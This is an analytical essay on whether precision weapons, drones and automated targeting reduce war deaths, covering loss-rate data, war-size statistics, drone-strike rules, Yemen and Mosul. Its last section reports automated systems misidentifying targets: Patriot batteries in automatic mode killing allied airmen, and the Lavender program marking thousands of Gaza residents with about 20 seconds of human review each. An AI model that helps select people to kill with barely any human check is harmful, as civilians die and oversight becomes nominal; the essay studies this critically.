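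It is unclear how much of the decline was due to dispersion alone. Yigit calculated the space per soldier by assuming one battlefield depth for each war, 17 kilometres for the First World War and 57 for both the Second World War and 1973. The calculated space per attacker grew 4.8-fold between the world wars, but the assumed depth grew 3.3-fold, so the frontage per attacker grew only about 1.4-fold. Lawrence measured only soldiers per kilometre of front, because the depth of a unit's position is hard to determine, and also found only a little over a 1.5-fold difference, while casualty rates fell much more. He also found that the number of soldiers per kilometre hardly changed between Napoleon's time and the American Civil War, although daily losses fell.

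Lawrence lists three ways in which soldiers made themselves harder to hit. They spread out, fought from farther away, and made better individual use of cover. These changes are connected, since a soldier in a tight line cannot choose his own cover. Lawrence looked for a mathematical relationship between casualties and dispersion but found none, and neither had two other analysts he asked. There is good evidence that soldiers adapted, but nobody has measured how much each change contributed. In a later comment in *Dispersion versus Lethality*, Lawrence concluded that changes in how soldiers deploy and protect themselves have outweighed the increases in killing power.

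None of this evidence covers mass drone warfare, since Yigit's last battle took place in 1982. As Lanchester's equations imply, a camera drone can take away much of the protection that armies gained by spreading out. Dispersion still forces the enemy to use a drone on each soldier, but that protects people only while drones are scarce. Yigit suspected that an army could spread out only so far before it lost the ability to act together.

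Before the full-scale war in Ukraine, the Dupuy Institute saw reasons why losses might rise or fall. Thinly spread and constantly moving forces might lose fewer people. But long-range precision weapons could expose supply and support troops who used to be fairly safe, and night vision and constant drone surveillance could end the usual drop in losses after dark. These were informed guesses that can now be checked against evidence from the Ukrainian front.

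### Safer days, longer battles

A war with a lower daily loss rate can still kill more people if it lasts longer. Suppose an army of 50,000 loses 20 percent of its soldiers, or 10,000, in a one-day battle that decides the war. A second army of the same size loses only 1 percent a day, or 500 soldiers, but fights for 200 days and replaces everyone it loses. Its casualties pass the first army's on the twenty-first day and reach 100,000, twice its original strength. If one casualty in five is killed, which the Dupuy Institute treats as typical of modern combat, the first army has 2,000 dead and the second 20,000.

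Replacements account for more than half of the difference. Without them, the second army would shrink by 1 percent a day. After 200 days it would have suffered roughly 43,000 casualties and have about 13 percent of its soldiers left. An army that loses a fifth of its soldiers in a day usually has to stop, while one that loses 1 percent a day can keep fighting as long as its government can find recruits. A low daily rate may therefore help to prolong the fighting.

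Yigit's data fit this picture up to 1918. The average battle lasted 1.5 days in the Thirty Years' War and 8.3 days in the First World War, yet armies lost about the same share of their soldiers per battle in both. Attackers lost 22 percent in each war, and defenders lost 27 percent in the first and 28 percent in the second. But attacking armies were nearly nine times as large in the First World War, so their average casualties per battle rose from 5,000 to 43,000. Of the four factors, the daily risk fell, but the number of people exposed and the days of fighting together rose by more.

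### The largest wars

Statistics of whole wars avoid the problem of deciding when a battle starts and ends. The most widely used collection, the Correlates of War project, covers wars between states since 1816 and counts only soldiers among battle deaths. *Great power conflict*, a research profile by the British career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports that the median of the project's 95 wars killed 8,000 soldiers, while the mean was 334,000. The Second World War alone killed almost 17 million soldiers, more than half of the total. An invention that halved the deaths in the other 94 wars would have reduced the total by less than a quarter.

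Many researchers describe this pattern with a power law, in which the chance of a war shrinks by a fixed factor each time its size is multiplied by ten:

*share of wars that kill at least x soldiers = constant ÷ x^(α − 1)*

The exponent α determines how quickly wars become rarer as their size increases. In six papers and one book that fitted the law to battle deaths, estimates of α range from 1.35 to 1.74, with a mean of 1.60. If α is 1.60, a quarter of the wars that reach 100,000 deaths go on to reach a million. Wars that kill between one and ten million people are then a quarter as common as those that kill between 100,000 and a million, but ten times as large, so together they kill 2.5 times as many people. For any α below 2, each larger class of wars adds more to the expected toll than the class below it.

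| α | Wars that reach ten times a given size | Deaths in each tenfold size class, compared with the class below | Chance that a war as large as the Second World War goes on to kill 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 45% | 4.5 times | 1 in 9 |
| 1.60 | 25% | 2.5 times | 1 in 40 |
| 1.74 | 18% | 1.8 times | 1 in 95 |

The last column applies the formula far beyond any war on record, and its results vary tenfold across the range of published estimates. Bear Braumoeller, an American political scientist, made the best-known extrapolation in his book *Only the Dead*. His model gives each war a chance of about 1 in 200 of becoming twice as bad as the Second World War. If a new war keeps starting about every two years, that implies a chance of roughly one in six by 2100. The model also gives each war a chance of about 1 in 3,300 of killing everyone, or 1.5 percent over a century with 50 wars.

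80,000 Hours considers the 1.5 percent estimate too high. A war that killed everyone would be more than 100 times larger than the Second World War, its logistics would be extremely complex, and leaders would have strong reasons to stop before that point. On the other hand, the estimate may be too low because the model leaves out civilians, who in many wars die in numbers comparable to soldiers, and draws on wars fought with horses and cannon.

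Statisticians also question whether the power law is the right curve. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman compared it with several alternatives in 2009 and found no reason to prefer it for wars. González-Val found in 2015 that a lognormal distribution, whose tail eventually thins out faster, fitted as well. Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky argued in 2004 that the very largest wars are rarer than the law predicts. They suggested that the public turns against a war as it draws in more people, and that governments can manage only so many allies and fronts. But they based their claim about rarity on the 13 largest wars, which are too few to settle the shape of the tail.

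This dispute does not affect the claim that a few large wars account for most of the deaths, because that claim describes what has already happened. The expected toll of war therefore depends mostly on whether great powers fight each other, for instance over Taiwan, and on whether they can stop once they have begun. A weapon that made ordinary wars 20 percent less deadly but slightly raised the chance of a very large one could easily raise the expected toll. The record cannot show whether precision or autonomous weapons do this, because most of the wars in it came before these weapons. 80,000 Hours worries that autonomous systems could speed up a war, leaving people less time to negotiate an end to it.

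Technology is also a poor guide to how much of a population a war kills. Of the wars since 1816, the Paraguayan War of 1864–70 killed the most soldiers relative to the combined population of the countries involved, about 30 per 1,000 people. Genghis Khan's conquests may have killed more than 9 percent of the world's population, compared with about 3 percent in the Second World War. His armies fought mainly with bows, which score 20 on Dupuy's index, the same as swords.

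### Better medicine

Death counts can also fall because more of the wounded survive. The American political scientist Tanisha Fazal argued this in her 2014 article *Dead Wrong?*, a reply to scholars who had taken the long decline in battle deaths as a sign that war itself was declining. Better disease prevention, treatment near the front, evacuation and body armour had made deaths fall faster than casualties. A war could injure as many people as before and still look smaller in data on battle deaths.

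The effect is largest for conflicts near the cut-off researchers use to define a war, commonly 1,000 battle deaths. Suppose enemy fire hits 4,000 soldiers. If three are wounded for each one killed, 1,000 die and the conflict counts as a war, but if nine are wounded for each one killed, 400 die and it does not. Very large wars pass the cut-off either way, but their death tolls also depend on the quality of care.

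The older figures suggest that much of this improvement is recent. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization gives a general ratio of one killed to 3.5 wounded for battles from the sixteenth century to the early twentieth, and one to 3.4 for American troops in the Second World War. The First World War ratio of one to 5.2 was unusual because gas injured many soldiers but killed few. These ratios understate the benefit of medicine because they leave out men who died of disease or died weeks later of infected wounds.

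Dupuy's loss rates include the wounded as well as the dead, so better medicine cannot explain the decline in these rates. Better medicine can explain part of any decline in battle deaths, but only if the wounded reach a surgeon in time. Drones have made that so difficult in Ukraine that the killed-to-wounded ratio there appears to have reversed.

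## Studies of guided bombing and drone strikes

Yigit's battle records stop in 1982, before guided weapons became common. Later evidence on these weapons comes mainly from air campaigns, and most of it concerns civilians, because the enemy could usually do little harm to the bombing side's aircraft. Almost everyone agrees that accuracy lets an air force destroy a target with far fewer bombs, but researchers disagree about whether air forces use this advantage to kill fewer people or to attack more targets.

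### Fewer bombs per target

The Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group, compares how many 2,000-pound bombs and how many flights it took to hit a target of 6,000 square feet, about the area of a large house. In the Second World War it took 9,000 bombs and 1,500 bomber flights, and in Vietnam 176 bombs and 44 flights. In the 1991 Gulf War it took 30 unguided bombs and eight flights, or one laser-guided bomb and one flight. In practice, Gulf War crews dropped an average of 2.2 bombs per target, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, because they dropped a second one in case the first failed. Conetta (2017) estimates in *‘Precision warfare’* that destroying a target now might take an eighth of the aircraft and 2 percent of the weapons that it took in the Vietnam era.

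Amos Fox, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, gives the percentage of munitions that were guided in four American-led campaigns. A briefing published by NDIA, an American defence-industry association, gives the number of guided weapons. Dividing that number by the percentage gives a rough total for all munitions, guided and unguided.

| Campaign | Length in days | Guided weapons | Guided share | Implied total of all munitions |
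|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | 43 | 17,162 | 8% | 215,000 |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 78 | 6,708 | 29% | 23,000 |
| Afghanistan, 2001–02 | 176 | 12,001 | 60% | 20,000 |
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | 30 | 17,799 | 68% | 26,000 |

The two wars against Iraq used almost the same number of guided weapons. The guided share rose because air forces dropped far fewer unguided bombs in the second war. The wars had different aims, so accuracy explains only part of the decline in unguided bombs. But according to Air Force Magazine (2000), laser-guided bombs already did 75 percent of the damage in the 1991 Gulf War, though they made up only 4.3 percent of the munitions.

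Guidance also became cheap. The NDIA briefing prices a Tomahawk cruise missile at $1.965 million and a 2,000-pound JDAM at $23,938. About $180 million would buy 7,500 JDAMs or 92 Tomahawks.

Guidance does not reduce a bomb's blast. According to Conetta, a 2,000-pound bomb exploding in the open has an 83 percent chance of incapacitating an unprotected soldier within 100 metres, and a 55 percent chance between 100 and 200 metres.

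### The same kind of weapon under a stricter rule

American drone strikes killed far fewer civilians in Pakistan late in Barack Obama's presidency than at its start, although they still used missiles fired from drones. *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) argues that a change in the rules for approving strikes caused the decline.

The Bush administration had required "reasonable certainty" about civilian harm, which allowed for some civilian deaths. In May 2013 Obama announced that strikes outside declared war zones would require near certainty that the target was the right person and that no civilian would die. The target also had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. Before the change, crews could attack groups of men because they behaved like militants, for instance by exercising at what looked like a training camp. Under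 the new standard, crews had to positively identify the target, and commanders gave more weight to computer estimates of bystander deaths and to legal review.

The data came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom that compiled a minimum and maximum death count for each strike from news reports and official statements. Raman and colleagues used the midpoint. Officials told them in interviews that the stricter standard had come into use well before the speech, and they dated it to July 2011. They describe 351 strikes, but their printed totals add up to 430. Subtracting those totals from one another gives figures for three periods.

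| Period | Strikes | Civilians killed | Civilians killed per strike | Others killed per strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2011 | 263 | 607 | 2.31 | 6.3 |
| July 2011 to May 2013 | 106 | 83 | 0.78 | 5.6 |
| After May 2013 | 61 | 7 | 0.11 | 5.4 |

Civilian deaths per strike fell about twentyfold, while reported militant deaths per strike hardly changed. A change in the size of the explosions would probably have changed both figures. The pattern fits a change in whom the crews attacked and when, but this interpretation depends on reporters and officials having correctly sorted the dead into militants and civilians.

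Raman and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to estimate how much of the fall was due to the rule. They fitted one straight line to monthly civilian deaths before July 2011 and another to those afterwards, then measured the gap between the lines at that date. If nothing else changed abruptly that month, the gap is the effect of the rule. With a window of 22 months on each side, the estimate was 12.6 fewer civilian deaths a month. A similar calculation gave 2.2 fewer deaths per strike and a rise of 20 percentage points in militants' share of the dead. Raman and colleagues then assigned each later strike the death toll of a randomly chosen strike from Obama's earlier years, and concluded that the rule had prevented 320 deaths.

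The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears from these figures. Researchers usually want a less than 5 percent probability that chance alone would produce so large a gap. For the monthly result, that probability is 3 percent by one method of calculation, but 7 percent by a stricter method and 14 percent with a window of 48 months. When Raman and colleagues looked for a jump in the individual strikes instead of monthly totals, they found none. The choice of July 2011 also makes the test more likely to find a sharp fall, because the officials' accounts pointed only to a window of about a year, and a computer search narrowed it down by looking for the sharpest break in the death figures.

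Other things also changed in those years. By 2011 American forces had killed many of the most wanted leaders, militants may have changed their habits, and drones and their sensors were improving. Raman and colleagues respond that neither the number of strikes nor the number of militants killed jumped in July 2011. This is evidence against another sudden cause but not against gradual ones, and the three periods look more like a steady decline than a single step. E-International Relations, an academic website, also reports that the 2013 policy never applied to parts of Pakistan. Its yearly averages for Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia fell most between 2009 and 2010, before July 2011. Part of that fall is due to a cruise missile attack in Yemen that killed as many as 41 civilians and inflated the 2009 figure.

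So the rule probably saved lives, but 320 is best read as an upper estimate because it attributes the whole improvement to the rule. It is less clear whether the rule would work elsewhere. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, the same three researchers write that their data show no trade-off between protecting soldiers and protecting civilians. But few of the strikes they studied were meant to rescue American troops under fire. They also note in their paper that when General Stanley McChrystal rewarded soldiers in Afghanistan for "courageous restraint", more civilians survived and more Americans became casualties.

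### Drones against manned aircraft

In April 2016 Micah Zenko and Amelia May Wolf wrote in *Foreign Policy* that drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia killed 35 times as many civilians as air strikes by manned aircraft in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. In July the Obama administration published its own count for strikes outside war zones, which seemed to imply a ratio of 59. Either ratio would refute the argument that drones are a humane weapon if it measured the effect of the aircraft.

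E-International Relations attributed much of the 35-to-1 ratio to how Zenko and Wolf calculated it. They divided deaths by the number of strikes for drones but by the number of bombs and missiles for manned aircraft, which dropped 44,402 bombs and missiles in 12,896 strikes. Counting strikes for both lowers the ratio to about 10. For Iraq and Syria, they also averaged the count from Airwars, a group that monitors reports of civilian deaths, with a much lower Pentagon count, but they did not reduce the drone count in the same way. Using only the Airwars count roughly halves the ratio, to about 5. Most of the remaining difference comes from comparing different years, since the drone figures go back to 2009 and the campaign in Iraq and Syria began in August 2014.

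| 2014 to June 2016 | Strikes | Civilians killed (minimum) | Killed per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Syria, mostly manned aircraft | 12,896 | 1,278 | 0.099 |
| Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, mostly drones | 130 | 8.7 | 0.067 |

On this comparison, the drone campaigns killed about a third fewer civilians per strike. The ratio of 59 comes from official figures of about 0.19 civilian deaths per drone strike and 0.003 per strike in Iraq and Syria. But the second figure counts only the 41 deaths the military had acknowledged by then, while Airwars had counted 1,422. Official counts for the drone campaigns were also low, at between a quarter and a half of the independent counts, but years of review had brought them much closer.

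The corrected comparison is no firmer as evidence in favour of drones, because the drone rate rests on nine deaths, the average count from three databases. One more strike like the cruise missile attack of 2009 would have raised the rate to 0.38, almost four times the rate in Iraq and Syria. Single disasters also matter in the Iraq and Syria campaign. In June 2015 Dutch F-16s hit their intended target, an Islamic State weapons factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija, and tens of thousands of kilograms of explosives stored there blew up. According to Jacobin's *The Many Casualties of Precision Warfare* (2026), at least 85 civilians died, about as many as 860 strikes would be expected to kill at 0.099 deaths per strike.

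Estimates of deaths per strike depend on the source for the number of strikes. For Afghanistan in 2015, the American air command recorded 411 strikes and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism recorded 135, so the same death toll gives a rate about three times as high with the bureau's count. By the bureau's figures, drones carried out two thirds of the strikes but caused less than a third of the civilian deaths. Most of that difference comes from a manned gunship's attack on a hospital in Kunduz, which killed 42 people.

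The theatres also differ. In Pakistan and Yemen, drones targeted individuals who lived among civilians, while in Iraq and Syria aircraft often supported troops along a front. Manned aircraft and drones both fire guided weapons, so no version of the ratio compares guided weapons with unguided ones. A drone's real advantage may be that its crew can wait for a better moment to fire. In May 2016 the crew hunting the Taliban leader Mullah Mansour reportedly waited until his car was alone on a highway before firing.

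### More strikes

Dividing deaths by strikes hides the number of strikes. The toll of a campaign is

*deaths = strikes × deaths per strike*

In the table above, the campaign in Iraq and Syria killed about one and a half times as many civilians per strike as the drone campaigns, but about 150 times as many in total, because it involved a hundred times as many strikes. If greater accuracy cuts deaths per strike to a fifth, total deaths still rise when the air force carries out more than five times as many strikes.

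The low price of guided bombs makes such an increase possible. Suppose that a Tomahawk strike kills one bystander on average and a JDAM strike only 0.1. An air force that spends $180 million on Tomahawks can make 92 strikes, killing 92 bystanders. If it spends the same sum on JDAMs and finds a target for each, it can make 7,500 strikes, killing 750. In practice, targets, crews and fuel run short before bombs do, so 750 is an upper limit.

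Conetta adds that air forces may offset the extra safety by attacking targets they would once have avoided. In the hypothetical case below, an air force with unguided bombs attacks only in open country, because a raid on the town would kill too many people. Guided bombs would kill fewer people in either place, so the air force attacks both.

| Targets | Deaths per target, unguided | Deaths in total, unguided | Deaths per target, guided | Deaths in total, guided |
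|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in open country | 3 | 300 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 100 in a town | 20 | 0 (no attack) | 4 | 400 |
| All | | 300 | | 450 |

Each attack is at least five times safer than it would have been with unguided weapons, yet the death toll rises by half. If the commander would otherwise have bombed the town with unguided weapons, 2,300 people would have died, and accuracy would have saved 1,850 lives. The volume argument therefore depends on what the commander would have done without guided weapons, which strike records do not contain.

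The records partly support the argument that drones lead to more strikes and so to more civilian deaths. Raman and colleagues report that Obama authorised drone strikes outside declared war zones at ten times Bush's rate, and they attribute this partly to drones putting no American soldiers at risk. The surge of American troops into Afghanistan, which borders Pakistan, also contributed. But more strikes do not always kill more civilians. Between 2009 and 2010, the average number of strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia rose from 55 to 117, while minimum civilian deaths fell from 94 to 42.

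Accuracy might also increase the number of wars. In a podcast, Bateman and Stern (2026) argue that the laser-guided Paveway bomb led generations of American leaders to believe they could win wars at little cost. Conetta counts American air campaigns in a dozen countries since the end of the Cold War, none of them against an existential threat. He proposes judging precision warfare by all the deaths in the wars that followed quick victories, 160,000 in Afghanistan and 300,000 in Iraq. That goes too far, because those totals include people killed by insurgents, militias and ground troops, and nobody can say how many of the wars would have happened without guided bombs. Experiments can test more directly whether precise weapons make the public more willing to support a strike.

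### Deliberate attacks in Yemen

All the arguments so far are based on the assumption that the attacker would rather not kill civilians. In *A New Autocratic Way of War?* (2025), Marius Bales and Max Mutschler, of a German peace research institute, study the air war that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates began in Yemen in 2015 against the Houthis, an armed movement that controls the capital and most of the population. They conclude that both states used precision strikes to harm civilians systematically.

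The main source of data is the Yemen Data Project, which recorded 25,054 air raids up to March 2022. Campaign Against Arms Trade's *The war on Yemen's civilians* (2025) reports that 28 percent hit clearly civilian targets, 32 percent hit military ones, and 39 percent hit unidentified targets. Almost half of the identified targets were therefore civilian. The raids killed 8,983 civilians, or 0.36 per raid, and the Center for Civilians in Conflict (2026) also treats a figure of about 9,000 as conservative. That rate is more than three times the one in Iraq and Syria, but a "raid" may contain several strikes, so the comparison may have the same flaw as Zenko and Wolf's.

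In a shorter 2026 article, *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*, Bales and Mutschler argue that the coalition tried to make life unlivable in the Houthi-controlled west in order to drive people out and weaken Houthi recruitment. It hit wells, water plants, farms, fishing boats, markets, bridges and hospitals, but only in that region. Commanders would have judged it a waste to carpet-bomb such small, scattered targets with unguided weapons, but guided bombs made an attack on a single well cost-efficient. In the volume equation, accuracy therefore added a class of strikes whose purpose was to harm civilians.

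Air strikes hit more than 130 bridges in Yemen between 2015 and 2019, according to data from the Yemeni Archive, a human rights documentation project, cited by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. In several cases aircraft came back hours later and hit the same bridge again, which is hard to explain as a mistake and is good evidence of intent. Intent is less clear in other cases. In 2018 a strike on a market in the northern town of Dahyan hit a school bus and killed between 43 and 51 civilians, most of them children. Investigators found remains of a laser-guided bomb nearby. The coalition first called the attack legitimate and later admitted a mistake.

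Bales and Mutschler attribute the pattern to politics. Autocrats control the media and face no free elections, so killing civilians abroad does them little political harm at home. In Syria, where Saudi and Emirati aircraft flew with American intelligence and under American targeting rules and control, their strikes were more closely limited to military targets. As in Pakistan, strikes with similar weapons harmed civilians to different degrees under different rules, but the comparison is loose because the two campaigns also had different enemies and aims.

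Outside pressure seems to have restrained the coalition somewhat. Its raids became less frequent after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018 and the coalition came under international scrutiny. Bales, Heinze and Mutschler (2023), in *Zooming In on the Yemen War*, count 779 coalition strikes between January and March 2022, just after the UN Human Rights Council voted to end its monitoring of the war. But the Houthis also attacked Abu Dhabi and Dubai with missiles and drones that January, and the Emirates increased their strikes in response, so the end of monitoring cannot fully explain the number of strikes.

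The theory explains other cases less well. Bales and Mutschler concede that Israel, a democracy, has caused immense civilian harm in Gaza. They attribute this partly to weakening checks on its government, and also to a broader idea of what counts as a military target and to AI-assisted target lists. In Yemen, air strikes caused 1,336 civilian casualties in 2025, up from 297 in 2024, and American strikes caused more than half of the 2025 total, according to *Saudis Join Israel, US and UK in Resuming 2025 Strikes on Yemen*. Human Rights Watch's *Strikes Endangering Civilians in Yemen and Saudi Arabia* (2026) also describes the Saudi-led coalition's first strikes on the Houthis since the truce of April 2022.

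The count of 8,983 leaves out indirect deaths. The UN estimated that the war had killed 377,000 people by the end of 2021, more than 150,000 of them in the fighting and the other 227,000 or so indirectly. If attacks on water, food and transport caused a tenth of the indirect deaths, they killed some 23,000 people, about two and a half times the recorded deaths from the raids. Nobody has measured the real share, and blockade, poverty and the ground war also contributed.

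### Accurate strikes that fail

Fox argues that precision raises the death toll even when the attacker wants to spare civilians. An accurate strike often fails to achieve its purpose because the target has left, survives, or matters less than planners thought. The attacker then strikes again, endangering more bystanders. Fox calls this the precision paradox. In March and April 2003, American air strikes targeted 13 senior Iraqi leaders and killed none of them, but more than 100 civilians died.

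Fox's main example is the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2016–17. Islamic State fighters dug passages between buildings, so when a guided bomb destroyed one house, the survivors moved to the next and aircraft bombed that too. Coalition aircraft also bombed unimportant objects to encourage hesitant Iraqi troops. They fired warning shots over buildings before destroying them, which used more munitions and did not reliably get people out. The battle lasted nine months and destroyed more than 40,000 homes. The Pentagon estimated 320 to 1,400 civilian deaths, while several non-governmental organisations estimated 10,000 to 11,000. Islamic State, which used residents as human shields, caused some of those deaths, and Fox accepts that each side's share of the responsibility cannot be determined from public sources.

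The National Interest's *Are Smart Bombs Actually Killing More Civilians?* turns the argument into arithmetic. If a guided strike kills one civilian but takes five attempts to succeed, and a conventional strike kills two but succeeds the first time, the conventional strike is better, with two deaths against five. In general, the expected number of deaths for each target successfully dealt with is

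*deaths per attempt ÷ chance that an attempt succeeds*

In the example, the guided strike has a one in five chance of success and the conventional strike is certain to succeed. The conventional strike kills fewer people only because of that second assumption. Most of the failures Fox describes come from bad intelligence or an enemy who moved, and both would also affect an unguided bomb. If the conventional strike also succeeded one time in five, it would kill an average of ten people for each success, compared with five for the guided weapon. To kill fewer people than the guided weapon, it would need to be more than twice as likely to succeed. That might be true of a barrage that flattens a whole block, but a barrage would also kill more than two people.

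Fox's own figures support the same conclusion. He cites an estimate that one tonne of guided munitions achieved as much as 12 to 20 tonnes of unguided ones in the Gulf War, so an air force that hit every target five times with guided munitions would still have dropped less than half the tonnage. He regards the Gulf War as a single case and believes that later wars were less efficient. He also says that guided and unguided campaigns cause comparable destruction, but concedes that nobody can test this by rerunning Mosul or Raqqa with unguided bombs. Fox's mechanism is real and explains why precise campaigns kill more people than their planners promise, but it does not show that they kill more than imprecise ones would.

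Defenders of guided weapons cite the targeting process as much as the guidance. In Just Security, writers with military experience describe how American planners first check whether civilians are within the weapon's effective radius. If so, they can switch to a guided bomb, delay the fuse so that it explodes inside the building, change the direction of attack or move the aim point. If some civilians are still at risk, the planners estimate how many will die, and a higher estimate requires a more senior officer's approval. An unguided bomb allows few of these adjustments. The writers also warn that many of these procedures come from wars against insurgents and would be unworkable against an enemy of similar strength, because there would be too many targets, too little time and less reliable information. The evidence from Pakistan is therefore of little use for predicting how civilians would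 fare in a war between great powers.

A fair test of Fox's claim would compare guided and unguided attacks on the same kind of target, in the same place and with equally good intelligence, and count civilian deaths per target destroyed. Such comparisons sometimes arise by chance. In 1991, laser-guided bombs did not work through heavy cloud or smoke, so weather influenced which weapon a crew could use. Fox notes that stocks of guided weapons have run low in several recent campaigns and that air forces may fill the gap with unguided ones, so researchers could compare the weeks before and after a shortage. To test the volume argument, researchers would instead compare the number and type of targets attacked by air forces that received cheap guidance kits and by similar ones that did not. Both studies would need detailed strike logs, but Fox says that most such data are secret or have never been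 compiled.

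## Investigations of mistaken strikes and automated targeting

Strike logs are mostly secret, so much of what outsiders know about wrongly chosen targets comes from inquiries, leaks and press investigations after a disaster. These accounts inform the debate over whether software should have any part in deciding whom to attack.

### Can software obey the laws of war?

Two legal rules matter most here. Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at fighters and military objects, and to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain.

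Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. He reasoned that a robot can hold fire until the evidence is clear because it doesn't need to protect its own life, and that it would not act from fear or anger or distort new information to fit its expectations. As evidence of how people behave, he cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians, for instance by hitting them unnecessarily. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each decision to fire and block any shot that broke a coded rule. He wanted machines to do better than people, but accepted that they would still make mistakes.

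Human Rights Watch replied in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that the hard cases depend on intention. A man running towards a checkpoint may be an attacker or a frightened father, and fighters often wear civilian clothes. Proportionality is harder still, because the military value of destroying a truck changes with the course of the battle and no formula converts it into an acceptable number of dead civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adds in its advocacy paper, *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, that the user of an autonomous weapon will probably not know whom or what it will hit, and so can hardly weigh the harm.

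Arkin's claim is about averages, so in principle one could test it by comparing the number of unlawful killings per thousand engagements by machines and by soldiers in similar situations. Nobody has those figures. There are only individual cases, in which the mistake is sometimes in the data, sometimes in the software's analysis of the data, and sometimes in a person's check afterwards.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

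The Patriot is an American ground-based air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software classifies each one, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. In semi-automatic mode the crew orders each launch. In automatic mode the system fires at anything it classifies as a threat unless the crew stops it.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the British board of inquiry, the Patriot's software misidentified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile heading for the crew's radar, because its criteria were broad enough to cover such missiles from all over the world. The crew queried the aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, but got no answer, probably because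 of a power fault that the airmen didn't know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't check what they saw against other units' data. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the jet if they had waited. New Lines Magazine also attributes the loss to the transponder, the crew's training and the missing equipment.

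A person approved that shot, but he could check only the screen, which was already wrong. In the following days, an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar after his instruments warned him that an enemy radar was tracking him. Automatic mode played a larger part in another mistaken Patriot launch, ten days after the first. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how a Patriot unit saw a ballistic missile that did not exist, apparently because of interference between radars. The launchers were on standby as a safeguard. An officer ordered the crews to make them ready, and because the system was in automatic mode, it immediately launched two missiles, which killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet.

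A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. This was understandable, because a ballistic missile leaves no time for a long discussion, and the batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles in the same campaign, any of which could have killed far more people than the two mistakes did. More recently, according to New Lines Magazine, an American warship shot down a US Navy Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. Both crew members ejected safely.

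### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister site Local Call published an investigation of a program called Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces most of the article. According to the officers, the program scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at its peak it marked about 37,000 people as possible targets.

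Human Rights Watch (2024) says the software probably uses positive unlabelled learning. Engineers give it a set of people the army already believes are militants and a much larger set the army knows nothing about. The software finds traits that people in the first set share and looks for them in the second. A book by the head of the Israeli intelligence unit behind the project lists traits such as belonging to a chat group with a known militant and changing phones often, though many people change phones in a war.

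The officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred names by hand and found that 90 percent had links to Hamas. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

The staff checked people whom the program had already selected, so an error rate of 10 percent on a list of 37,000 means the army had wrongly marked 3,700 people. If "accuracy" had instead meant that the program sorted 90 percent of all residents correctly, and 40,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million people were militants, it would have marked 36,000 militants and 226,000 civilians.

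Even so, 3,700 is probably too low. With a sample of 300, the true error rate could be 7 to 13 percent by chance alone, or 2,400 to 5,000 people. The definition of a militant matters more than this sampling error. One source said the training data included civil defence workers, and a check that counted "affiliation" with Hamas could mark a man as correctly identified when he was not a lawful target. On days when targets ran short, officers also lowered the score at which a man became a target, and the program then added police officers and civil defence staff. If the 30,000 highest-scoring names contained 10 percent errors and the next 7,000 contained 40 percent, the full list would have 5,800 errors, nearly 16 percent. An earlier sample of only the highest-scoring names would still show 10 percent.

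None of this gives the number of people killed by mistake, because nobody outside the military knows how many of the 37,000 the air force attacked. The officers disagree. One said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, mainly to save bombs, which would mean it ended about when the army approved automatic use of the list. Another said the army added tens of thousands of names to its tracking software a few weeks into the war.

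Misidentified men may also have been a minority of the civilians these strikes killed. The officers said the army preferred to bomb junior militants at home, usually at night, with unguided bombs, and that it allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each militant. In the hypothetical cases below, the air force plans 100 strikes on homes, and each bomb kills the same number of bystanders whether or not the target was a militant.

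| List | Bystanders killed per strike | Strikes | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One name in ten wrong | 5 | 100 | 510 |
| No wrong names, so ten strikes never happen | 5 | 90 | 450 |
| One name in ten wrong | 1 | 100 | 110 |

A stricter rule on bystanders would save 400 lives, compared with 60 for a perfect list. By the officers' account, most of the blame therefore lies with human decisions made after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, when the army began to target every member of the armed groups at home, whatever their rank. The software still increased the number of strikes, as cheap guidance kits can, because no staff could have compiled such a list by hand.

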